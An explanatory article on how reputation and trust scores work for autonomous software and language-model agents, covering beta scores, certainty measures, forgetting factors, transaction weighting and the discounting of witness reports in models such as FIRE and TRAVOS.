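# Reputation scores among autonomous agents

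## What is a reputation score, and why would autonomous agents need one?

A reputation score is a number, or a set of numbers, that summarises how an agent has behaved, so that others can decide whether to deal with it. Suppose a program is preparing a software release for a small company and has a few dollars to spend on a security audit of the code. Four other programs offer to do the audit at about the same price. The company's program has to pick one and pay it without having dealt with any of them before, and it can't tell from their advertisements which one will go through the code carefully and which will send back a page of plausible boilerplate.

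Markets of this kind already exist. A payment protocol called x402 lets a program pay for an online service as part of the request. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, counted 66.1 million such payments between 23 March and 26 August 2026, from 162,882 buyers to 50,390 providers. The median payment was one cent. Anyone can list a service there and describe it however they like.

A human buyer can rely on a brand name, written reviews or, as a last resort, a court. Ramji and colleagues consider the substitutes available to software and find them all inadequate. Curators who vet providers by hand cannot keep up with the number of new services. A credential certifies who a provider is, but not how well it works. An outside evaluator can hold the payment until the work passes inspection, but may set a one-dollar minimum on purchases that typically cost a cent. The researchers are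 proposing their own system, which gives them a reason to criticize the alternatives, but their point about the evaluator's fee is hard to dispute.

Some purchases don't require a reputation score. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for handing tasks from one agent to another, notes that a buyer need not trust the producer of a result that is easy to check, such as a formal proof. But open-ended research takes a great deal of labour to check. The security audit is also hard to check, because a report that lists no flaws looks the same whether the code is clean or the auditor did no work.

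### Trust and reputation

The programs in this example are autonomous agents, meaning that each chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, without approval of each step. A programmer may write an agent's rules by hand, or the agent may learn its behaviour through training, as any agent built on a language model does.

Trust is one agent's expectation that another agent will do what the first relies on it to do. *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (Wang, Hang and Singh, 2014) treats Alice's trust in Bob as her prediction that he will serve her well. *The influence of trust score on cooperative behavior* (Ignat, Dang and Shalin, 2019) describes reputation as a community's collective opinion of one participant, whereas trust is personal and differs from partner to partner.

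Suppose Bob has carried out a hundred audits and 95 of them went well. The five failures were the only jobs Bob has done for Alice. The public record shows a success rate of 95 per cent, which is a good guide for a newcomer. Alice should rely on her own experience instead, because she wants to know how Bob will treat her, and the record shows how Bob treats clients in general. The difference may not be bad luck. Ignat and colleagues describe a "playbook" attack, in which a provider serves a few clients badly, keeps the savings and still has a high average.

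They also compared how well the two kinds of number predicted behaviour, using data from two earlier experiments in which people played a trust game. In the game, a sender passes money to a receiver, the sum triples on the way, and the receiver decides how much to give back. In nearly all rounds, a trust score predicted what players would do next better than their average past behaviour did. For receivers in round seven of one experiment, the trust score accounted for 58 per cent of the variation and the average for 20 per cent. This advantage may well come from the better formula rather than from personal history, because the trust score included a penalty for betrayal and the average did not, and the players did not know which partner they were facing.

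An agent deciding whether to delegate a task needs both the other agent's public history and its own threshold for trusting that agent. Tomašev and colleagues describe a delegator that compares the two. The threshold is private and depends on the task, so an agent with an excellent reputation can still fall short when the stakes are high.

### Sorting and sanctioning

A reputation score can help distinguish good agents from bad ones (sorting), and it can penalise bad behaviour (sanctioning). *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* (Jurca and Faltings, 2007) explains the difference with a web service and a barber. A web service runs the same program for every request. Clients' results differ only by chance, so past ratings are a fair estimate of what the next client will get. A barber has to make a fresh effort for each customer. Because the customer pays in any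 case, the barber gains by doing a quick, sloppy job and moving on to the next. Ratings matter here because a complaint loses the barber future customers.

*The Digitization of Word of Mouth* (Dellarocas, 2003) gives a numerical example of the temptation to cheat. A seller can deliver a poor product, which costs nothing to make and is worth 1 to the buyer, or a good one, which costs 1 and is worth 3. Buyers bid and pay before delivery. If each buyer comes only once and knows nothing about earlier sales, the seller always delivers the poor product. Buyers foresee this and bid 1, so the seller earns 1 per sale. A seller that could commit to quality would receive 3, spend 1 and keep 2, so being free to cheat leaves the seller worse off. A public record of past sales can substitute for that commitment, as long as future sales are worth enough to the seller.

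Some designers claim only that their models help agents sort reliable partners from unreliable ones. Wang and colleagues, for example, assume that each agent has a fixed type that rewards and penalties don't change, and that it treats all its clients alike. They do not expect their model by itself to improve any agent's conduct.

For AI agents, whether a score affects conduct depends on who can react to it. A model that has finished training and handles every request in the same way is like the web service, because a bad rating may warn others off but doesn't change how the model behaves. The company that runs the model is more like the barber, because it can secretly switch to a cheaper model but could lose business if clients notice. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) treats reputation as a kind of capital that brings in future work, and that its owner can either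 preserve or give up for the gain from a single fraud. In their model, the threat of losing it weakens when an agent can cheaply start again under another name.

### The cycle, and who keeps the record

Reputation systems run in a cycle. Two agents interact, one or both report how it went, and the system aggregates the reports into a score. Other agents consult the score when they decide whom to deal with, and their interactions produce new reports. On the auction site eBay, a well-studied example, buyer and seller could each rate the other as positive, neutral or negative after a sale, and the site published the totals for the past six months. In a field experiment that Ignat and colleagues cite, buyers paid an established seller on average 8.1 per cent more than a newcomer for the same item.

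Reputation scores are based on incomplete information. In the early eBay data that Dellarocas summarises, buyers left a rating after 52.1 per cent of sales, and 99.1 per cent of their comments were positive. Sellers may have behaved well, or unhappy buyers may have kept quiet for fear of a bad rating in return. Even honest reports can mislead, because an agent can improve its history by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks, as Tomašev and colleagues note. Besides using the score to choose agents, they would place those with little reputation under spending caps and mandatory oversight, and let those with a strong record work with minimal intervention.

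Some systems don't use reports. Anduin, which Ramji and colleagues built, uses payments as evidence instead, so buyers don't have to do anything extra. But a payment shows only that somebody bought something, and it takes repeat purchases to suggest that the buyer was satisfied.

On eBay, one company collects all the ratings and calculates the scores. A distributed system has no central collector, so Alice asks Carol about Bob, and if Carol has no experience of Bob, she may refer Alice to someone else. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) applies this distributed approach to agents built on language models. Each agent keeps its own table of reputations, which combines its direct evidence with testimony from others. Testimony can adjust what the agent has seen but cannot outweigh it. A central server gives everyone the same full record, but everyone then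 depends on the server staying up and on its operator being honest. Without one, Alice depends on Carol, who may not answer or may be unfair to Bob.

Designers must also decide whether everyone gets the same score. Amazon shows all buyers the same average for a seller. Anduin's rating depends on the buyer. It finds other buyers who pay the same providers as this buyer, then rates the other providers they use. Ramji and colleagues tested it by predicting which new provider a buyer would use next. One version ranked the right provider first for 23.6 per cent of buyers, compared with 3.7 per cent when providers were ranked by number of customers. The test did not measure whether the buyers' choices were good. Anduin computes its ratings from a single public history of payments, so a personal score does not require a distributed system.

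The score can also vary with the task. *AgentReputation* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) proposes a separate record for each context in markets for coding agents, where skill at one kind of task does not reliably carry over to another. For the company with code to audit, a provider's high score for writing patches would be weak evidence of skill at auditing. Older models already split ratings by aspect of service. *Explaining Reputation Assessments* (Nunes, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) describes one called FIRE, in which an agent rates quality and timeliness separately. The drawback of splitting the record is that each part rests on fewer cases.

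### Helping those who help others

Theorists reduce the sanctioning problem to very small games. In the donation game, one agent can give up an amount *c* to give another a larger benefit *b*. Suppose *c* is 1, *b* is 3, and two agents, A and B, decide simultaneously whether to help each other.

| | B helps | B does not help |
|---|---|---|
| **A helps** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −1, B gets 3 |
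| **A does not help** | A gets 3, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

A gets 1 more by not helping, whatever B does, and the same holds for B. If each agent maximizes its own payoff, both therefore get 0, although each would have received 2 if both had helped. A game is a prisoner's dilemma when an agent's payoffs rank in this order, from highest to lowest: refusing to help an agent that helps, mutual help, mutual refusal, and helping an agent that refuses. The donation game is the version in which each act of help takes one fixed amount from the giver's payoff and adds another fixed amount to the receiver's. In studies of reputation, often only one of the two agents can give at each meeting, so any return has to come later.

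If agents A and B meet repeatedly, A can base its help on how B treated it last time. This is direct reciprocity, and it needs only memory, not a score. *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept* (Marsh, 1994) gives the example of vampire bats. A bat that has fed well shares blood with one that has not, and the bats it has helped nearly always share with it when it fails to feed.

Direct reciprocity fails between agents that meet only once, which is the usual case online. In the eBay data, 89 per cent of buyer–seller pairs did business only once in five months. Indirect reciprocity means helping those who have helped others. Suppose A gives up 1 unit to help B, and C, who knows this, later gives A a benefit of 3. A comes out 2 ahead even if B never returns the help. For this to work, C has to learn what A did, and a reputation score is a compact way to pass that on. Jurca and Faltings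 describe the same effect in markets. A single partner who remembers being cheated already deters cheating to some extent, and sharing that memory across a large population multiplies the future business that honest behaviour can earn. Whether helping leaves A better off depends, among other things, on how likely C is to know A's record.

### Origins

The idea of building trust into software agents goes back to Marsh's 1994 doctoral thesis. Researchers who designed groups of artificial agents had tended to assume that all of them were trustworthy, which Marsh thought was workable only in a laboratory. He developed formulas that an agent could use to decide whom to cooperate with, and tested them on simple simulated agents. Marketplace ratings developed separately. eBay opened in September 1995 without formal contractual guarantees for its sales and relied on public feedback to get strangers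 to trade. By the beginning of 2003, it had 49.7 million registered users. *Reputation systems* (Resnick, Kuwabara and colleagues, 2000) describes the general difficulty of dealing with strangers over the internet.

In the models of Biswas, Sen and Debnath (2000) and Birk (2001), software agents learned whom to trust from their own dealings. Jurca and Faltings judge that this takes too long in a large online market. In the models of Schillo, Funk and Rovatsos (2000) and Yu and Singh (2002), agents asked acquaintances, and acquaintances of acquaintances, about a stranger. This is quicker, but Jurca and Faltings object that these models gave acquaintances no reason to take part and did little to protect the asking agent from false answers.

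## How is a score calculated from a history of interactions?

The simplest score is a running total. *Evaluating Reputation Systems for Agent Mediated e-Commerce* (Gaur, Sharma and Bedi, 2013) describes eBay's score as the number of positive ratings minus the number of negative ones, counting only ratings from different users. A total can rank an agent above a more reliable one because it has done more jobs. An agent with 200 good jobs and 100 bad ones scores 100, while an agent with 90 good jobs and 10 bad ones scores 80, even though the first agent fails a third of the time.

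An average removes the advantage of sheer volume. Amazon averages its star ratings. Buchegger and Le Boudec's reputation system, designed for mobile networks in which devices pass on one another's messages, likewise measures how often a device misbehaves relative to its total activity. But an average ignores volume, so an agent with three good jobs out of three scores higher than one with 90 out of 100. Three successes are weak evidence, since an agent that fails half its jobs has a one-in-eight chance of getting its first three right.

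### The beta score

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a score that takes both the average and the volume into account. After *r* good outcomes and *s* bad ones, the score is

(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

In effect, every agent starts with an imaginary record of one success and one failure, so a newcomer has a score of 0.5. Three successes in three give 4/5, or 0.80. Ninety in a hundred give 91/102, or 0.89. The two imaginary outcomes count for a lot beside three real ones and for very little beside a hundred. Each of the three formulas puts a different agent on top:

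| Record | Total | Average | Beta score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 good, 0 bad | 3 | **1.00** | 0.80 |
| 90 good, 10 bad | 80 | 0.90 | **0.89** |
| 200 good, 100 bad | **100** | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The formula comes from probability theory. Suppose an agent succeeds at each job with a fixed probability *x* that nobody else knows. The model starts with a prior in which every value of *x* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After *r* successes and *s* failures, the plausibility of each value is proportional to *x*^*r* (1 − *x*)^*s*. This is a beta distribution, which gives the system its name. The score is the mean of the distribution, which is also the predicted probability that the next job will go well. Laplace used the same formula, known as the rule of succession, to predict future events from past ones.

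The system's designer chooses the prior. In a market where nearly every agent is competent, a starting score of 0.5 underrates most newcomers, so a designer could instead start them with nine imaginary successes and one imaginary failure. Wang and colleagues, whose model also uses counts of good and bad outcomes, allow any starting values that suit the system.

The two counts need not be whole numbers. In Jøsang and Ismail's system, a client who is half satisfied can add 0.5 to each. A central server combines clients' ratings by adding them, and it needs to store only two numbers per agent. The system publishes the result on a scale from −1 to 1, as (*r* − *s*) / (*r* + *s* + 2), so that a newcomer's rating is 0. The change of scale doesn't affect how agents rank.

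Calculating a score requires deciding what counts as a good outcome. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), a study of language-model agents that negotiate with one another repeatedly, the model makes this judgment and ordinary code does the arithmetic. After each negotiation, the model reads the public transcript and outputs a count of its positive and negative observations of each counterpart, with a note citing the rounds that support the count.

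*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a live service where AI agents look up and rate websites, tools and other agents. A small language model can grade each interaction from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless) against written descriptions of each level. When a second model regraded 3,306 comments by AI agents, the two models agreed closely at the ends of the scale but differed by 0.23 on average in the middle, and using an exact formula to calculate a score from the grades doesn't remove that disagreement.

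### How certain is the score?

Seven good outcomes and one bad one give a beta score of 0.80, the same as three good outcomes out of three. The score does not show how much evidence it is based on. A score of 0.80 from three outcomes is good enough for a one-cent purchase, but for an expensive one, the buyer might prefer a provider with a long record to a promising newcomer.

Wang and Singh (2010), in *Evidence-Based Trust*, therefore calculate a second number, the certainty. Imagine a graph with every possible success rate from 0 to 1 along the bottom and a curve showing how plausible each one is. With no evidence the curve is a flat line at height 1. Evidence raises the curve near the observed success rate and lowers it elsewhere, while the area under it stays at 1. Certainty is the area by which the curve rises above the flat line:

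certainty = ½ ∫ |*f*(*x*) − 1| d*x*, taken from *x* = 0 to *x* = 1

Here *f*(*x*) is the height of the curve at *x*. The integral is multiplied by ½ because it counts every shift in the curve twice, once where the curve rises and once where it falls.

Wang and Singh illustrate the idea with a bin of ten balls, each black or white. If the only information is that at least three are white and at least two are black, the chance of drawing a white ball is between 0.3 and 0.8. The certainty is 0.5, the share of balls whose colour is known.

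Certainty grows with the amount of evidence. Five successes in ten interactions give a certainty of 0.46, and 50 in 100 give 0.70, although the score is 0.5 in both cases. By the same formula, three successes in three give 0.47 and 90 in 100 give about 0.84.

In Wang and Singh's measure, certainty falls when the evidence conflicts. Four good outcomes give a certainty of 0.54, three good and one bad give 0.35, and two of each give 0.29. Three unanimous outcomes provide about as much certainty as ten evenly divided ones. An earlier measure by Jøsang depends only on the number of outcomes, so it gives 0.80 for all three sets of four. Wang and Singh's measure fits the underlying statistics better, because an even split is compatible with a wider range of success rates than a unanimous record is.

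Cairn uses the simpler kind of confidence measure, *n* / (*n* + 3), where *n* is the amount of evidence, whether or not the ratings agree. The published score is a weighted average of the beta score and the neutral value of 0.5, with the confidence as the weight on the beta score. One rating of 0 for a new service lowers the beta score to 0.33, but the confidence is only 0.25, so the published score falls only to 0.458. Cairn also shows the confidence next to the score, which distinguishes a service with no ratings, whose score is 0.5 and confidence is 0, from a service with a hundred mixed ratings, which may have the same score but a confidence near 1.

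By default, Cairn doesn't recommend services with a confidence below 0.3. This threshold is low, since two fresh ratings are enough to meet it. But in a simulation with agents that answered correctly only some of the time, the final scores were close to the agents' true accuracy, differing by 0.017 on average.

### Forgetting old evidence

Neither the beta score nor the certainty depends on the order of events. An agent that did 90 good jobs and then 10 bad ones has the same score as one that did the 10 bad jobs first, though most clients would hire only the second.

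Jøsang and Ismail handle this with a forgetting factor, a number between 0 and 1. Before adding each new outcome, the system multiplies both old counts by the factor. With a factor of 0.9, the latest outcome has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.9, the one before that 0.81, and so on. A factor of 1 keeps every outcome at full weight, and a factor of 0 keeps only the last outcome. At 0.9, the agent whose ten failures came last scores 0.37, and the agent whose failures came first scores 0.92.

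Forgetting matters most when a reliable agent turns bad. Without it, an agent with 100 successes has to fail 101 times before its score drops below 0.5. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, seven failures in a row are enough, however long the agent's perfect record was. Scores recover just as quickly, which some designers want. *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adopts a forgetting score for language-model agents partly so that the agents can recover from past errors.

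A smaller factor speeds this up further. *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) works through an example with a factor of 0.5. After five successes the agent's score is about 0.75, compared with 0.86 without forgetting. A single failure then lowers it to just under 0.5. Whether a client should react this strongly to one failure depends on what it knows about the agent.

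Forgetting limits the evidence behind a score to the equivalent of 1 / (1 − factor) interactions. With a factor of 0.9, the weights 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … add up to 10, so the score never rests on more evidence than ten interactions would provide. With this factor, an agent that has never failed can't score above 0.92, and by Wang and Singh's formula the certainty of its score can't exceed 0.72. Without forgetting, a hundred straight successes give a score of 0.99 and a certainty of 0.95.

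Forgetting also makes the score noisier. If an agent always has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at a job, a forgetting factor of 0.9 gives it a score that averages around 0.83 and typically varies by 0.06 in either direction, no matter how many jobs it does. Without forgetting, its score after 1,000 jobs will typically be within 0.01 of its true success rate. When a client compares two equally good agents by scores that use forgetting, any difference will mostly reflect recent luck.

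### Stable and changing agents

ElSalamouny and colleagues worked out when the benefit of forgetting outweighs this drawback. Their model agent has several internal states, each with its own success rate, and may switch states at every interaction. Clients see only the outcomes. One version has four states, with success rates of 100, 70, 30 and 0 per cent. The researchers calculated the average squared difference between the beta score and the agent's real chance of success at the next interaction, for different forgetting factors and different probabilities of staying in the same state.

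If an agent never changes state, it is best to forget nothing, because more evidence only improves the estimate. Forgetting nothing is also best for an agent that changes state more often than not. It has probably left the state that its latest outcomes reflect, so its long-run average is the better forecast. Forgetting helps with agents in between, which stay in one state for a while and then move to another. For these agents, a factor that is too small leaves too little evidence about the current state, and one that is too large mixes in evidence from earlier states. The error depends heavily on the exact factor for agents that stay in the same state more than 90 per cent of the time.

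Buchegger and Le Boudec suggested setting the factor to 1 − 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of interactions over which an agent's behaviour stays about the same. A factor of 0.9 therefore suits agents that stay the same for about ten interactions. ElSalamouny and colleagues object that the rule comes with no way to estimate *m*. Sometimes, though, the cause of a change is public, as when a software agent runs the same model for months until its operator announces a replacement. A long memory would suit such an agent, provided its record is restarted whenever the model changes.

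Wang and colleagues avoid choosing a forgetting factor by having Alice treat her own past record of Bob as if it were advice from another agent. After each batch of dealings, she checks how well the record predicted what Bob did and adjusts the weight she gives it accordingly. In a simulation with a provider that succeeded 90 per cent of the time, this method beat every fixed rate of forgetting. With a provider that behaved perfectly for half the run and then failed every time, rapid forgetting at a fixed rate also predicted accurately, but it kept certainty low throughout because it discarded good evidence during the long stretches when nothing changed.

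The researchers also tested their method on the ratings of five Amazon sellers, who had received between 60 and 452 ratings each. They rescaled the stars to run from 0 to 1 and predicted each rating from the ones before it. The best fixed factor was 0.82, which gave an average error of 0.35, compared with 0.34 for the adaptive method. Both errors amount to more than a full star, so neither method predicted the next rating well. The adaptive method's main advantage is that it doesn't require finding the best fixed factor, which can only be done after the ratings have been collected.

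### Busy agents and idle agents

In the systems described so far, old evidence loses weight only when new evidence arrives. For example, one score in *MiniRep* (2026), a paper on debates among language-model agents, is updated after each task to 0.85 times its old value plus 0.15 times the agent's latest result. If nobody observed the agent on that task, the score stays the same. An agent could therefore disappear for a year and return with its old score, even if the model behind it had changed.

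The alternative is to give ratings less weight as they age. In Cairn, a rating's weight halves every three days. Chard and colleagues chose this because services and tools deteriorate even when nobody is rating them. A service with 90 good and 10 bad ratings, all new, has a published score of 0.88. After three weeks without a new rating, its score is 0.52 with a confidence of 0.21, and Cairn no longer recommends it.

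Making ratings fade with time favours busy agents. Suppose two agents always get perfect ratings at full weight, one once a day and the other a hundred times a day. With Cairn's settings, the quieter agent's published score levels off at about 0.72 and the busier one's at 0.99. With a forgetting factor applied per interaction instead, both would end up with the same score, but the evidence about the quieter agent would be much older. A specialist whom clients need once a month would score poorly on Cairn, since most of its last rating has faded by the time the next one arrives. A longer half-life would help the specialist, but a busy agent's decline would take longer to show.

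Designers also have to decide what happens to an idle agent's score. Cairn lets it drift back to 0.5. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) describes a protocol for groups of agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. It shrinks both counts by the same proportion, including the imaginary outcomes of the prior, so an idle agent with a score of 0.89 keeps that score while the amount of evidence behind it falls. This makes sense if the agent has probably stayed the same and its clients also check the amount of evidence. Clients that look only at the score can't tell a stale 0.89 from a fresh one.

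Letting scores drift back to neutral has a drawback, because it also clears bad records. In one of Chard and colleagues' simulations, some agents answered correctly at first and then always wrongly. Their scores fell, and other agents mostly stopped using them. Once the bad ratings had faded, the unreliable agents got new requests and answered them wrongly, so their scores fell again.

If a client saves a copy of a score, the copy doesn't fade as the live score does, so the client may see no change for days and then a sudden drop when it next fetches the score. Chard and colleagues advise clients to treat every score as valid only at the moment they read it, and to look it up again before acting.

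### Large deals and small ones

The calculations described so far give every outcome the same weight, whatever was at stake. Gaur and colleagues found that most of the systems they reviewed ignore the size of a transaction. A seller can then build up a good score through many small, honest jobs and cheat on a large one. Gaur and colleagues call this the value-imbalance problem. At the one-cent payments typical of the x402 market, a thousand honest sales total only about ten dollars.

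Jøsang and Ismail's beta reputation system can weight each outcome by its value, so that many small successes don't hide a large failure. Suppose an agent does 50 one-dollar jobs well and then fails at a job worth $1,000. Its score is 0.96 if every job counts equally, but 0.05 if each job is weighted by its dollar value.

But weighting by the dollar would give an agent that has done a single $1,000 job well a score of 0.999, as if it had succeeded a thousand times. One job is still only one piece of evidence about how reliable the agent is, even if a lot of money depended on it. Capping the weight can prevent this. Jobs worth $100 or more might count in full, and smaller ones in proportion to their value. The 50 small jobs then count as half a success and the failure as one full failure, for a score of 0.43. The agent with a single large success gets 0.67. Jøsang and Ismail similarly wanted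 to keep transactions of negligible value from dominating the score.

Gaur and colleagues propose a different formula, in which each deal raises or lowers a seller's score by a fraction of its current level, and the fraction is larger for larger deals. In their small case study of four buyers and six sellers, one seller completed five deals worth 700 each and then cheated on a sixth worth 2,000. Its score fell by more than it would have for a smaller deal. But a deal's value has a fairly weak effect. In their figures, a deal worth 2,500 moves the score only about 1.8 times as far as a deal worth 100, and under the formula even a deal worth almost nothing has half the maximum effect, so a patient seller could still build a good score from many small deals.

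Their formula also gives less weight to repeated deals between the same two agents, on the reasoning that praise from many buyers reveals more than repeated praise from one. In their example, this reduces the effect of a deal by 38 per cent. This conflicts somewhat with the Anduin system, which relies on repeat purchases as a sign of satisfaction. Both can be right, because a client's return suggests that this client is content, but its twentieth rating adds little about how the seller treats anyone else.

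### Separate scores for separate tasks

In Wang and colleagues' simulation, one provider alternated between good and bad service every two time steps. Every method they tried, with or without forgetting, was off by about 0.5 on average, which is no better than guessing. A restaurant with experienced waiters at dinner and novices at lunch has a similar pattern, and separate scores for lunch and dinner would solve the problem there.

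The reliability of language-model agents also depends heavily on context, according to *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025). Suppose the company that wants its code audited is considering a provider that has done 100 jobs, 90 of them successfully, which gives it a score of 0.89. Eighty of the jobs were patches, of which 78 succeeded, and 20 were audits, of which 12 succeeded. The provider scores 0.96 for patches but only 0.59 for audits. The company should go by the audit score, even though it rests on less evidence and has a certainty of 0.56, compared with 0.84 for the whole record.

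Cairn also keeps separate scores for seven aspects of service: accuracy, speed, cost, reliability, safety and two that are specific to language models. Those two are how much text the model has to process to do the job and how much of its limited working space a tool takes up. A client can rank services by the aspect that matters most for its task, such as speed for urgent work or safety for handling medical records.

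*Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* instead combines quality and punctuality into one number, with fixed weights. A single number is easier to use, but the fixed weights apply the same priorities to every client. An agent that delivers excellent work late can have the same score as one that delivers mediocre work on time.

Even for a single task and a single aspect, two agents with the same score can differ in ways that matter to a client. Suppose one agent does ten half-satisfactory jobs, while another does five perfect jobs and fails completely at five. Both histories add 5 to each count, so both agents have a beta score of 0.5. A client that can repair mediocre work but can't survive a complete failure would much prefer the first agent. The Dirichlet model, a generalisation of the beta score, keeps a separate count for each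 level of quality, so the client can see how often the worst outcome occurs.

Roles need separate scores as well. An agent may pay promptly as a buyer but deliver poor work as a seller. One model in the review by Gaur and colleagues rates agents in both roles. An agent may also report on others, and one that does good work may not report honestly.

With ten kinds of task and seven aspects, a provider has 70 scores. A hundred ratings that each cover one task and one aspect would average fewer than two per score, so most scores would depend more on the prior than on the record. One compromise is to start a provider's audit score at its overall score instead of at 0.5, and to give that starting point the weight of two outcomes. The provider with 12 good audits out of 20 would then score 0.63 instead of 0.59. A provider with the same overall record but no audits would start at 0.89, which is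 reasonable only if skill at other jobs is a good predictor of skill at auditing.

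## How can an agent use what others report?

An agent's most reliable evidence about a partner comes from its own dealings with that partner, because it saw what happened and judged the result by its own standards. But most partners online are strangers, so Alice will usually have no first-hand evidence about Bob, while dozens of other clients may have some.

Other agents' witness reports can mislead Alice. Carol may have misjudged Bob's work, or may have different standards from Alice. Carol may also have a motive to distort her report. Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006) note in *TRAVOS* that a rater may overrate a provider it works closely with and underrate a competitor. Even an accurate report is a poor guide if Bob treats Alice and Carol differently.

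An agent that combines reports can also count the same event more than once. Suppose Bob did one bad job, for Carol, and she told Dave and Erin about it. If Alice asks all three about Bob, she hears three complaints and gives him a beta score of 0.20, when one failure should give him 0.33. To prevent this, witnesses should report only the outcomes of their own dealings. Dave can tell Alice to ask Carol, but he shouldn't pass on Carol's complaint as his own.

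### Finding witnesses and weighing their reports

In *REGRET*, Sabater and Sierra proposed a model in which every agent works out reputations for itself. After each deal with Bob, Alice rates him and stores the rating. Her direct trust in Bob is the average of those ratings, with more weight on recent ones. She also calculates how reliable the average is from how many ratings she has and how well they agree.

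To use witness reports, Alice needs a map of the social ties among agents. She uses it to find agents that are likely to know Bob, choose which of them to ask, and decide how much weight to give each answer. For example, praise from Bob's business partner should count for less than praise from a client with no stake in his success. Sabater's monograph on the system adds two more sources. Neighbourhood reputation is based on what Alice knows about the agents Bob associates with, and system reputation is based on his role, such as seller or member of a particular firm.

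Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006), in *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems*, object that REGRET does not specify how agents should build the map of ties between agents, which limits the use of its witness reports. This gap is serious in an open market, where agents have most reason to hide the ties that matter most, such as a shared owner.

Their own model, FIRE, combines four sources, any of which may be missing:

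| Source | What Alice uses | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction trust | Her own ratings of Bob | She has never dealt with him |
| Role-based trust | Rules about relationships, such as "agents with the same owner serve each other well" | No rule applies |
| Witness reputation | Ratings from Bob's other clients | She can't find them, or the search takes too long |
| Certified reputation | References that Bob collected from past clients | Bob has none to show |

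Alice finds witnesses by referral, starting with her acquaintances. An agent that has just joined may have no acquaintances, history or relationships, so Huynh and colleagues added certified reputation, in which Bob collects references and presents them to Alice. This takes Alice almost no effort. However, Bob will present his best references, so they are better evidence of what he can do than of what he usually does.

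FIRE's ratings run from −1 to +1. Within each source, a rating's weight is *e* raised to the power −(age/λ), where λ sets how quickly ratings fade. If λ is ten days, a week-old rating has half the weight of a new one. Nunes and colleagues set out how FIRE then combines the sources:

trust = Σ (*w* × *ρ* × *T*) / Σ (*w* × *ρ*)

For each source, *T* is the average rating, *w* is the importance Alice assigns to the source in advance, and *ρ* is the reliability of the average.

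Suppose Alice has had a few slightly disappointing deals with Bob, averaging −0.2. Witnesses rate him at 0.6 and his references at 0.9. She gives her own experience an importance of 2, witnesses 1 and references 0.5. Her own experience has a reliability of only 0.3 because she has had few deals with Bob, while witnesses have 0.8 and references 0.5. Multiplying importance by reliability gives weights of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.25, and the weighted average, 0.35, is Bob's trust value. If she keeps dealing with him and her average stays at −0.2 while its reliability rises to 0.9, his trust value falls to 0.12, because her own experience now has more weight even though the importance settings are the same.

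Huynh and colleagues tested FIRE in a simulated market where consumers used it to choose providers. Consumers did better with all four of its sources than with only one or two, and certified references made the model considerably more robust. But within the witness component, FIRE weights ratings only by age, so a liar's rating counts as much as an equally recent one from an honest witness.

### Checking witnesses against later outcomes

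TRAVOS judges each witness by how well its earlier reports matched what happened next. Alice first calculates a beta score and a confidence from her own record of Bob. The confidence is the probability that Bob's true success rate lies within a chosen margin of the score. If the confidence is high enough, she doesn't ask any witnesses, which saves messages and avoids the risk of false reports. Otherwise she asks witnesses, and each replies with how many good and bad outcomes it has had with Bob.

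If all witnesses were honest and Bob treated every client alike, Alice could add the witnesses' counts to her own, as though she had seen every outcome herself. But adding counts this way would let a liar gain influence by inventing large numbers. In an example from Teacy and colleagues, a provider's score is 0.66 based on the existing evidence. A witness that reports about 400 outcomes, half of them good, lowers the score to 0.61, and one that reports about 10,000 outcomes in the same proportion lowers it to 0.51.

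Alice therefore discounts each report before adding it. Suppose Carol reports 90 good outcomes and 10 bad ones, for a score of 0.89. TRAVOS divides the scale into ranges. With five equal ranges, for instance, this report falls in the top one, from 0.8 to 1. Alice looks up her past dealings with providers after Carol had given them a report in that range. Say there were ten, and nine went well. She uses these outcomes to calculate a beta distribution for how often providers succeed after such a report. The share of the distribution in the top range, 0.68, is the estimated accuracy of Carol's report.

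Next, Alice moves the report towards complete ignorance, in which every success rate is equally likely. Carol's report corresponds to a distribution with a mean of 0.89 and a standard deviation of 0.03, while ignorance has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29. Since the accuracy is 0.68, Alice goes 68 per cent of the way from ignorance to the report, which gives a mean of 0.77 and a standard deviation of 0.11. The beta distribution with those values corresponds to about 9 good outcomes and 2 bad ones, which Alice adds to her own counts.

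How much this matters depends on Carol's history. If Alice's own record with Bob is one good job and three bad ones, his score before any reports is 0.33. Carol's report changes it as follows:

| Outcomes after Carol's earlier top-range reports | Accuracy | Her 90 good and 10 bad count as | Bob's new score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | – | 90 good, 10 bad | 0.87 |
| 10 of 10 good | 0.91 | 36 good, 5 bad | 0.81 |
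| 9 of 10 good | 0.68 | 9 good, 2 bad | 0.64 |
| No earlier reports | 0.20 | 0.9 good, 0.4 bad | 0.40 |
| 6 of 10 good | 0.05 | 0.2 good, 0.1 bad | 0.35 |

TRAVOS discounts reports heavily. It removes almost nine-tenths of the evidence reported by a witness whose recommendations worked out nine times in ten, and nearly all of the evidence reported by a stranger. Since TRAVOS judges each range separately, Alice can learn to believe Carol's criticism while ignoring her praise. But it discards the reports of a witness that always says the opposite of the truth, even though they would be very useful to anyone who noticed the pattern.

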